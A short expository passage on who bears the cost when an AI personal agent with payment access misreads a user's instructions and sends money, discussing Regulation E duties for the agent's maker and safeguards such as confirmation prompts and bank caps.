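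Under Regulation E, a company that doesn't hold a customer's account can still take on some of a bank's duties if it issues her a means of access to the account and has no agreement with the bank. If an agent's maker gave Ana its own payment credential, it might have to investigate disputed transfers and refund unauthorised ones. This rule hasn't been tested on personal agents, and a transfer the agent made because it misread her instructions might still count as authorised.

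The maker is in the best position to prevent this kind of mistake. It can test how the model handles thousands of ambiguous requests and make the agent ask before it spends anything. Ana can choose a cautious setting, and the bank can cap the amount an agent may send, but neither can improve the model. A maker confident in its agent could promise to refund any payment outside the permission recorded in the agent's log. The question of who pays wouldn't have arisen with read-only access, because the agent could only have told Ana her balance.
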